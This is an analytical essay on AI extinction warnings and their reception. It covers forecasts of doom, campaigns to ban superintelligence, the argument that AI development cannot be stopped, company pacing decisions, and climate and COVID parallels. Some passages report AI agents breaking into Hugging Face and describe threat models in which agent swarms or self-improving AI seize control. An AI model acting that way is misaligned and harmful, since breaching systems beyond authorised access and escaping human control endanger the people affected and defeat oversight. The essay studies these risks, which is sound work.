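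All these warnings imply that some time remains. Coxon's is conditional, since he accepts the label "doomer" if it means someone who "thinks we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing". He suggested a temporary ban on making the models more capable, and thought that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face made informal agreements between American companies more likely. He was worried about fatalism among the people building AI, and ended by asking his former colleagues whether they would put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

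Geoffrey Irving gives worse odds but more time to act. He was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks what people do over the next "two to 10 years" will decide the outcome. He wants a pause now because he expects experts to keep disagreeing about the most basic questions until it is too late to change course.

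Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, is more hopeful than Irving and less sure of his own figures. He has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that in a recent BBC interview he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Newspapers changed some of these odds when they reported them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked why anyone should pay into a pension when there was a more than 10% chance of everyone dying before the next football World Cup, and attributed the forecast to a whistleblower at Anthropic. But Hubinger's 10% covered the next ten years, and it was Coxon who gave the end of the decade as a date. The columnist seems to have combined Hubinger's odds with Coxon's deadline,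 which shortens Hubinger's forecast by about six years.

The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) restated Hinton's estimate as an 80 to 90% chance of survival and asked how to make that "safer outcome" more likely. The subtraction is correct, and the question gives readers something to work for. However, the 80 to 90% could include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of AI.

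### Asking for a ban

Campaign groups usually tell people what to do about the danger as well as how bad it is. PauseAI, which organises street protests, is named after its demand. ControlAI, a non-profit, lobbies politicians to ban superintelligence, and its founder saw the outcry over Coxon as a "prime opportunity". In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti asked governments to ban superintelligence at home and seek agreements to prevent it elsewhere.

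Miotti also listed people who already supported a ban, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Researchers who study climate messages would call this an appeal to collective efficacy. It is most useful when supporters fear that too few others will join.

Miotti rejected the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just endorsed, writing that it would do "nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This is too strong, because slower development would give researchers more time to find a solution. It is also risky to tell supporters this, because if governments refuse a ban, anyone who believed him has no reason to campaign for the next best policy. The AI Policy Institute's poll found that most American voters already prefer mandatory safety standards to a ban. MIRI's plan for an off switch at least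 gives its supporters something else to ask for.

According to Miotti, Coxon's warning alerted lawmakers all over the world, though some were already concerned. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it. The bill, which had cross-party support, would also require Britain to lead efforts towards an international ban. An open letter demanding a prohibition had appeared in October 2025. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation of their own, and ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties.

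In mid-November, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Stop!* (2026), an open plea to developers to halt work on AI that rapidly improves itself "before it is too late and a model irretrievably takes control". He gave no odds or date, but he suggested alternatives, such as building specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and spreading the use of existing AI. Developers can act on this directly, so a message of this kind may suit them better than it would suit the general public.

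### The charge of scaremongering

Critics object that the numbers in these warnings are close to meaningless. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them predict something measurable by a fixed date, then waiting to see what happened. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems forecast both smaller disasters and enormous ones. People can compare the forecasts of smaller disasters with what happens, and the results may reveal something about the larger risks.

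Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, thinks forecasts of AI catastrophe vary so much "because we are clueless". The Irish Times gives two of her examples, which appear below with some of the others.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | AI kills everyone | No fixed date | About 50% |
| Nine expert forecasters in 2023 | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | By 2200 | 30.5% |
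| Hinton | AI ends humanity | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within 10 years | More than 10% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Less than 5% |
| A study with 89 "superforecasters" and other experts | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

Some of the variation comes from asking different questions. A catastrophe that kills most of humanity is more likely than one that kills everybody, and a forecast to 2200 covers a century more than a forecast to 2100. But some of these forecasters contradict each other. Killing everyone would include killing a billion people, so a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone by 2036 is incompatible with AIRO's chance of less than 5% that it kills a billion people by 2050.

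Véliz is right that such disagreement makes any single figure untrustworthy. But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closest to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with being clueless. Ignorance doesn't justify confidence that the risk is either small or large.

Irving doesn't claim that his 50% is precise; he uses it to convey how many fundamental questions remain open. But open questions alone don't imply 50%. Suppose there are three independent questions, each equally likely to go well or badly. If AI kills everyone only when all three go badly, the chance is 12.5%, but if one bad answer is enough, it is 87.5%. Irving's case for a pause is stronger than his case for 50%, since a pause could be worthwhile at either figure.

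The other part of Harford's complaint is that talk of AI doom takes attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction from the harms AI is causing now, but they didn't test concern about dangers unrelated to AI. Harford could still be right about politics, because newspapers and governments have less attention to spare than survey respondents do.

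Some critics suspect the speakers' motives. Véliz thinks the warnings may be partly marketing for some of the people who give them. AI enthusiasts have called Coxon's exit part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon replies that he no longer gains anything from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI.

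Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but it doesn't make him right. There is a little truth in the charge of a plot, because he consulted friends and people in AI safety, who then spread his statements, but he says he decided to leave on his own. Like most campaigns, this one organised its publicity, which doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

The remaining criticism of the warnings is that they frighten people to no purpose. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. China dismissed American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Neither pointed to anyone who had panicked. The visible reaction in the first week was political. The heads of rival companies agreed that development should slow down, and Trump said that a "strong and smart"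 president was the only guardrail the United States needed. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, but nobody knows how most of the people who saw it reacted.

The warnings also had some effect on people who didn't accept them. The columnist who quoted Coxon in the Cyprus Mail thinks the risk of extinction is probably "vanishingly small", but he expects AI to cause lesser catastrophes if companies go too fast, and he welcomed the slowdown. Like the people in the July focus groups, he didn't need to fear extinction to support safety measures. A campaigner who does fear extinction might still think it dishonest not to mention the risk.

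### What pessimism costs the pessimists

Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. About a month later he was setting up an institute to bring other mathematicians into the field. He admits that an international treaty would probably do far more good, but wants "all hands on deck", according to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* If mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

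Tsimerman's decision is hard to interpret because he had two reasons for it. He thought AI could kill everyone, and he no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. He had apparently lost hope in one career and responded by working hard on another. Gowers, also a mathematician, didn't share Tsimerman's level of concern. He agreed to advise the new institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

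Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. He was describing his actual finances, whereas the columnist in *The Irish Times* mentioned a pension only to open an article. His pessimism affects his plans for work much less than his plans for old age, since he is also president of MIRI, which tries to keep two years of spending in reserve.

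Other people with similar beliefs seem to live fairly ordinary lives. Liron Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, says he has been interested in existential risk for half his life. He puts the chance of doom at 50%, calls himself a techno-optimist about the short term, and hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*. Joe Benton, who had been on the same Mathematical Olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. He later wrote that "we may not survive this", but he had moved to METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, and was still working on the problem.

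These are anecdotes, and so are the accounts of tears, mourning and lost motivation in the discussions that followed Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. They show that some people who worry about AI suffer for it and that others combine deep pessimism with intense effort, but not how common either response is.

People who keep working in the field are much easier to find than people who stop. Suppose 1,000 people in the field come to believe that control will probably be lost, and 50 of them campaign in public. The other 950 might all keep working quietly, or 300 of them might leave for unrelated jobs. The essays, interviews and open letters would look the same in both cases. To learn which had happened, someone would have to follow a group of researchers or students from the start, including those who never said anything in public.

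Coxon at first decided only to leave Anthropic, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore", and realised later that resigning publicly might do some good. If he had left quietly after his four months as a researcher there, outsiders could not have known whether he had despaired, found a better job or just wanted a rest.

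## The public record: the belief that AI development cannot be stopped

Coxon worried about colleagues who think that "it's happening anyway". This kind of fatalism is only the belief that nobody can stop or slow AI development. It has little to do with despair, and people who hold it may expect AI to turn out well. Some of them run the companies that build AI or the governments that could restrain those companies. When a chief executive or a president gives up on restraint, a whole industry may carry on at full speed, which is a larger effect than a safety project losing one discouraged researcher.

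In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the belief in inevitable doom as self-fulfilling. He also wrote that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable", but he didn't consider whether the belief that nobody can slow AI might be self-fulfilling too.

### If we don't build it, someone else will

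Amodei argued that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. On this view, a company that holds back barely delays the technology, though it does affect who builds it.

If AI development cannot be stopped, carrying on can be the responsible choice. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it builds the most advanced model first, 15% if a less careful rival does, and 5% if everyone slows down. By its own estimates, slowing down alone raises the risk by five percentage points. Slowing down lowers the risk only if its rivals are more than 50% likely to do the same.

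If every company reasons this way and puts that likelihood at 30%, each calculates that stopping would leave a 12% risk. They all continue, and each can point to the others as proof that it was right. If they had all put it at 70%, stopping would have left an 8% risk, so they would all have stopped and been right to do so. Every company can use the argument as long as it believes it is the most careful, even though at most one of them can be.

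Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which differs slightly from the example above. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so it would race even if it were certain that they would stop. Reassurance would not change this, so only an enforced rule can help. In that example, a believable promise from the others would be enough, as it would be for the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind if their offer to stop when everyone else does is sincere. But a company that kept going while its rivals stopped could also win an enormous market, which makes its position more like a true prisoner's dilemma.

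The argument also assumes that somebody can win. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, pointed out that one side can pull ahead and benefit in an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win an AI race. A company that accepted this would have no reason to be first unless it thought it could keep control of what it built.

### Technologies that people have held back

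In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the idea that nobody can restrain a valuable technology. She observed that people who fear a machine that seizes control of the world often respond by trying to build a safer one sooner, and she thought not building such machines was at least worth considering. She listed technologies that people have slowed or abandoned despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, some vaccines, human cloning and several kinds of genetic engineering.

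A long list is weak evidence, because people may have abandoned some of these technologies for lack of profit. Two of her examples from genetics are worth checking, since scientists in several countries had the ability and a reason to go ahead.

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Scientists widely observed the moratorium, although nobody could have forced them to. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules, under which most of the work resumed. By 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by bacteria. The moratorium is a good precedent for a short pause, because competing researchers agreed to wait and the technology was still developed. It is a poor precedent for a permanent ban, because it lasted only about seven months and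 involved a small community of scientists, none of whom had billions of dollars at stake.

Editing the genes of human embryos is a harder test, because the prediction that "someone will do it anyway" came true. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. However, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and other countries did not rush to catch up, even though Grace thought the technology could make a country more competitive. One reason may be that edited children take two decades to grow up, while a better AI model can earn money within weeks. A single defector could also do more harm with AI, if one badly made system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

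Both cases contradict the general claim that restraint only changes who builds a technology. Neither technology offered rewards comparable to those of AI, so the cases don't settle whether the claim is true of AI.

### How talk of a race can help to start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI at Cambridge, separated the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety, from the dangers of talking as if there were one. Such talk can make countries less willing to share information or negotiate, and so can help create a race that did not exist. The same thing happens in Merton's example of two governments that arm because they think war is inevitable. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared project rather than a race.

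Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was rushing to build superintelligence, and that American policies based on the belief that it was could provoke it to do so. This plausibly explains how the belief could become true, but neither work measured how much the language changed what governments did.

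American officials have heard such language. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" and that the country leading in AI would shape the global order. A senator who believed both statements would want America to lead and see no point in discussing whether to slow down. Anthropic has also argued that democracies "must lead" in developing AI.

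Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's forecasts, also blames the people who sound the alarm, arguing that warnings of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people in every area) have sped up the race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this view some support in February 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and OpenAI might have existed anyway, but he was in a position to know.

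Marcus's charge fits some warnings better than others. A forecast that AGI is coming soon gives a listener a reason to speed up development if she believes rivals cannot be restrained, but a reason to negotiate quickly if she believes they can. In 2026 the companies heard alarming news about AI and began to say that restraint might be possible, so that year is a test of which belief people act on.

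### What the companies said in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models must have. The earlier version committed the company to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The new version keeps that commitment only when Anthropic holds a significant lead over its competitors.

If a company in second place pauses, somebody else sets the pace. But if every company adopted Anthropic's new rule, none would pause in a close race, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners. A promise to pause if everyone else does is more useful than that rule in a close race, as long as the companies can check on each other. When Anthropic made such a promise in June, the blog Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

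On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, a much weaker request than asking for a slowdown.

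OpenAI's own statement of support was similarly cautious, placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Mowshowitz thought preparing for it was urgent: "If we do not lay the groundwork in advance, it will be too late." His warning, like Russell's, is conditional. Employees at each company also learned from the letter that more than a thousand of their colleagues and competitors wanted the same thing.

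By September Altman was telling employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down, but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, attributes this to a Bloomberg report on 11 September. The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. He gave two reasons. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three measures:

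- Companies should give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that outsiders can verify what they do. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments should seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

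Neither of his reasons concerned rivals. He had gone from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to calling for slower progress without learning anything new about whether other companies or China would agree to slow down. He had already written in January that stronger evidence of danger might eventually justify much more significant action. His earlier forecast therefore depended partly on how frightened people were, which can increase.

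Altman agreed with him publicly and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public while continuing research at the same speed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions might give America enough of a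 lead to slow down safely, but China then has a reason to distrust the offer.

Alberto concluded, "So I guess it ain't happening."

### What had happened by December

Alberto was right that the governments refused to slow down, and there was still no agreement to limit the pace of development. The governments did take smaller steps. The White House had arranged an incident hotline with China, and a voluntary accord with the leading American companies supported measures similar to the embedded evaluators.

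OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If this is accurate, OpenAI stopped for a while without any assurance about its rivals, which a company should not do if it accepts the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway.

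On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect it better from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model for research aimed at making later models more capable. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

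These pauses were short and incomplete. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check the new one. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay.

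Most of the relevant lengths of time come from Amodei, and they are revealing when set side by side.

| Length of time | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones |
| At least 6 weeks | Anthropic's delay to its next model |
| 60–90 days | The wait that Amodei wants Congress to require of every company |
| Rarely more than a few months | The gap between the leading American companies |
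| Rarely more than 6–12 months | The American lead over Chinese models |
| 1–2 years | The extra time that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk |

A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead, so Amodei has grounds for calling it "very substantial" for one company. But it is very short compared with the one or two years he hopes for. No American company could wait a year or two by itself without falling behind the others. Even if they all waited together, they would probably use up the whole American lead over China. By his own figures, then, a slowdown that long requires either Chinese cooperation or a much larger lead.

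### Constraints that may be real

Calling competition inevitable may therefore be partly accurate. China is the clearest case, because American companies cannot slow it down by changing their own beliefs. Trump's refusal also matters, because coordination between competitors can raise legal problems and companies may need a government's help to agree on limits. A president who wants to win has little reason to provide that help.

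Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another constraint. Once a developer has published one, no government or company can recall every copy. A slowdown at the largest companies also gives the developers of open models time to catch up. In July, several companies whose employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" had just supported a public letter in favour of open models. Anthropic did not sign that letter, and Willison reports that Amodei instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

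Distillation complicates the claim that others would build the technology nearly as fast. If followers learn from the leaders' models, they will slow down somewhat when the leaders do. The gap between them partly reflects how long copying takes, so it doesn't show how fast the followers could advance alone. Nobody has published a good estimate of this effect for the companies closest to the frontier.

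Investment also pushes companies to keep going. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, and it had warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise can't show that investors welcomed the news. It still counts against the idea that investors always punish restraint.

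Some of these constraints depend on belief more than others. A published model stays published whatever people believe, but an investor's demands or a government's policy can change, and may depend on whether the investor or official expects everyone else to keep racing. Even China's speed depends partly on access to chips, and Anthropic says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power.

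Some people who call a pause impossible also do not want one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to state whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This is a useful question for anyone who says that AI cannot be stopped. If they answer no, their own opposition is one of the obstacles, and presenting it as a fact about rivals would be misleading.

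### Telling an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one

Merton tested for a self-fulfilling prophecy by looking at places where people had dropped the belief. For the belief that nobody can stop AI, the closest equivalent is a case where somebody slows down.

Forecasters could test the claim "if we don't, someone else will" by restating it as a specific prediction, such as "if Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks, a competitor will release one at least as capable by Anthropic's original release date". The prediction should also cover how carefully the competitor tests its model, because the argument for carrying on depends on the competitor being more reckless.

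If rivals speed up to exploit a delay, or take the leader's place by keeping to their schedules, that supports the forecast about a company that slows down alone, but it doesn't show that a joint slowdown is impossible. If they slow down too, the belief that they never would was wrong. Google's autumn releases can't settle this, because the company must have begun work on them well before Amodei announced the delay. OpenAI's September pause can't settle it either, because the company also had trouble with its own agents and might have paused regardless of what its rivals did.

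The Hugging Face incident alarmed all the companies at about the same time, so two companies that paused may have been reacting to it and not to each other. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is better evidence that companies influence each other, because he made it in reply to Amodei's. Amodei says this kind of influence is common. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead also encourage others to race, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

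Verification would help to show whether AI development can be stopped, and might also make stopping more feasible. At present a company that suspects its rivals of secretly continuing has no good way to check, so it may continue too. Evaluators with full access could confirm that a training run had stopped, which would give the other companies a reason to wait. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators' access so far falls short of what the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Until access improves, a company can sincerely predict that its rivals will not stop, and be right only because they predict the same of it.

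## Historical cases in which defeat was admitted too late or too early

It may take years to find out whether AI companies are right that their rivals will never stop, but some older arguments about whether to give up on prevention already have outcomes to examine. Climate campaigners had to decide when to prepare for warming they had hoped to prevent, and governments that had kept COVID-19 out had to decide when to stop trying. Neither the climate nor a virus makes plans against the people trying to control it, so these cases are a better guide to how people behave than to how AI would.

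### When adaptation looked like surrender

In climate policy, adaptation means preparing for the effects of a warmer world, for example by building flood defences. People discussing climate policy in the 1980s saw it as an important option, but for most of the next two decades many campaigners for emission cuts treated it as a kind of surrender. *Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007) quotes a comparison of these campaigners to religious conservatives who dislike sex education because they think it encourages dangerous experiments. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness". He was worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care to prevent a harm once there is some protection against it.

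Prevention had already partly failed by then, because past emissions had made some warming unavoidable. Pielke and colleagues add that even successful emission cuts take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate. People could accept this without giving up on cutting emissions, since closing a power station this year might help a town's future residents even though it won't protect the town from a flood next year.

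Developing countries asked for more attention to adaptation in 2002, and by 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had put it firmly back on the agenda. Al Gore also changed his mind. He told The Economist, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention", as quoted in Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*.

Pielke and colleagues argue that the long neglect of adaptation distorted policy. The UN climate convention counted only responses to human-caused warming as adaptation, although most of the damage from storms and floods would have happened without that warming. Rich countries' payments for adaptation were voluntary. In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for a sea-level rise of one to three millimetres a year but paid little attention to groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several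 centimetres a year or more, at least ten times as fast.

The Philippine example is good evidence of strange priorities, but it doesn't show how much harm the taboo did, because governments neglect groundwater for many reasons. New Orleans was badly prepared for Hurricane Katrina though scientists had expected such a disaster for decades, and campaigners' dislike of adaptation can hardly have been the main cause. Pielke and colleagues don't estimate how many more flood defences there would have been without the taboo. Two of them had been arguing for adaptation since at least 2000, so they were not neutral judges of the people who had resisted it.

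### Deadlines that pass

Campaigners often say that there are only a few years left to act on climate change. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains where these dates come from. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed this as a warming limit of 2°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added a limit of 1.5°C. Since warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, scientists could convert a limit into a "carbon budget", the amount people can still emit. Dividing the budget by the current rate of emissions gives the time left.

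In 2018 the IPCC estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Newspapers took the earliest date and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

Asayama and colleagues expect two bad reactions to such deadlines. People told to expect a cliff edge may become cynical when the date passes without an obvious disaster, and trust climate scientists less. Governments may extend the deadline, for example by letting the temperature exceed the limit for a while and promising to bring it back down. They mention fatalism only briefly, observing that the world seems to have a limited time to act and must otherwise "be resigned to our climate fate". They offer no data on how people respond to missed deadlines, and they accept that this deadline probably helped the youth climate movement to grow.

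In 2017 seven prominent figures set an earlier deadline, writing in *Nature* that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions didn't start to fall after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the date with the question "Now what?" Many activists carried on. De Moor and Marquardt's *Deciding whether it's too late* examines climate activists' growing sense that it may be too late to prevent dangerous change, and finds that some groups adopt this view without clearly changing their goals.

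Experts disagree about when the 1.5°C goal failed. Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, told Grist it had always been impossible, or very nearly so. In 2023 Chatham House's *Global warming* described it as still physically possible. In October 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the world would inevitably exceed 1.5°C, though he still wanted governments to bring the temperature back down. This admission came ten years late if Hulme is right, but at most two years late if Chatham House is.

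Guterres's position is close to the extension that Asayama and colleagues predicted. It is also sensible, because there is still plenty to prevent after a limit is missed. It is much harder to say what the delay changed. A government that had given up on 1.5°C in 2015 might have built more sea walls, or it might have put less effort into cutting emissions.

Warnings about AI that name a date run the same risk. If people are still in control in 2030, Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade will look foolish, even if the danger was real and people were lucky. A warning that the danger will last as long as developers lack a reliable method of control can't be discredited by a date passing.

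### Two exits from zero COVID

New Zealand and Hong Kong both kept COVID-19 almost entirely out for most of 2020 and 2021, using border quarantine, contact tracing and restrictions on daily life. Few people therefore had immunity from earlier infection, so most people's protection would depend on vaccines once the virus got in.

New Zealand moved away from eliminating Covid-19 only after its defences had failed. On 17 August 2021, after more than 100 days without community spread, officials found a case of the Delta variant. Only about 18% of the population was fully vaccinated, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health. The government locked the country down at once, but it couldn't stamp out the outbreak in Auckland. On 4 October, seven weeks after the first case, the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said that New Zealand would move away from elimination. Auckland stayed in lockdown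 until early December while more people were vaccinated.

By the time the more infectious Omicron variant was spreading widely in early 2022, 95% of New Zealanders aged 60 or over had received two vaccine doses. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022), which compares New Zealand with Hong Kong, reports that New Zealand's deaths peaked at 2.1 per million people per day.

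Hong Kong contained Covid for longer. It had no local cases between 9 October and 30 December 2021, according to *Contribution of low population immunity to the severe Omicron BA.2 outbreak*. Free vaccines had been available since February, but in late December only 49% of people aged 60 or over had received two doses. Omicron then spread from a quarantine hotel. Deaths peaked in March 2022 at 37.7 per million per day, 18 times New Zealand's peak.

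| Age | Two doses by 23 December 2021 | Two doses by 21 March 2022 | Deaths, 6 January to 21 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 63% | 81% | 496 |
| 70–79 | 45% | 69% | 977 |
| 80 and over | 18% | 39% | 4,182 |

Their data allow a rough estimate of how many of these people vaccination would have saved. If everyone aged 60 or over had died at the same rate as people in their age group who had received two doses, there would have been between about 1,400 and 2,800 deaths instead of 5,655. The lower figure uses the number of people vaccinated by the end of the wave, and the higher one the number vaccinated before it began. Vaccination would have prevented between half and three-quarters of the deaths, assuming that the people who missed out were otherwise as healthy as those who were vaccinated.

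Even a fall of three-quarters would have left Hong Kong's peak more than four times as high as New Zealand's, so something else must also have mattered. Hong Kong is far more crowded than New Zealand, only 7% of its older people had received a booster, and antiviral drugs arrived when the wave was near its peak. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because Singapore is crowded too, and Hong Kong's death rate on 12 March was 22 times Singapore's, based on figures in *Lessons learned from the fifth wave of COVID-19 in Hong Kong* (Cheung, Chan and Jin, 2022).

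Hong Kong's government tightened its restrictions in response to Omicron. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* (Yang, Lin et al., 2023) estimates that, without restrictions, each infected person would have infected about nine others at the start of the wave. With every available measure at its strictest, each would still have infected about three, and an outbreak shrinks only when that number is below one. Containment was therefore hopeless once Omicron was spreading, though officials didn't have this estimate in January. On 6 February they suspended contact tracing, in practice admitting failure.

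An admission of defeat in early January would have come only a few weeks sooner, too late for most older people to get two doses before the peak. Hong Kong needed to plan for failure in 2021, while containment was still working. Yang and colleagues suggest that containment's success, and the government's intention to continue it regardless of how many people were vaccinated, may have made vaccination seem less urgent. Places such as Singapore had treated containment as temporary, until they had vaccinated the people most at risk.

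This explanation is plausible but unproven. Smith and colleagues say the reasons for the low uptake are unclear, and cite a June 2021 survey in which 57% of people in Hong Kong were hesitant about vaccination or opposed to it. Still, the proportion of people aged 80 or over with two doses doubled within three months of the outbreak, which suggests that many had been waiting for a reason to get vaccinated.

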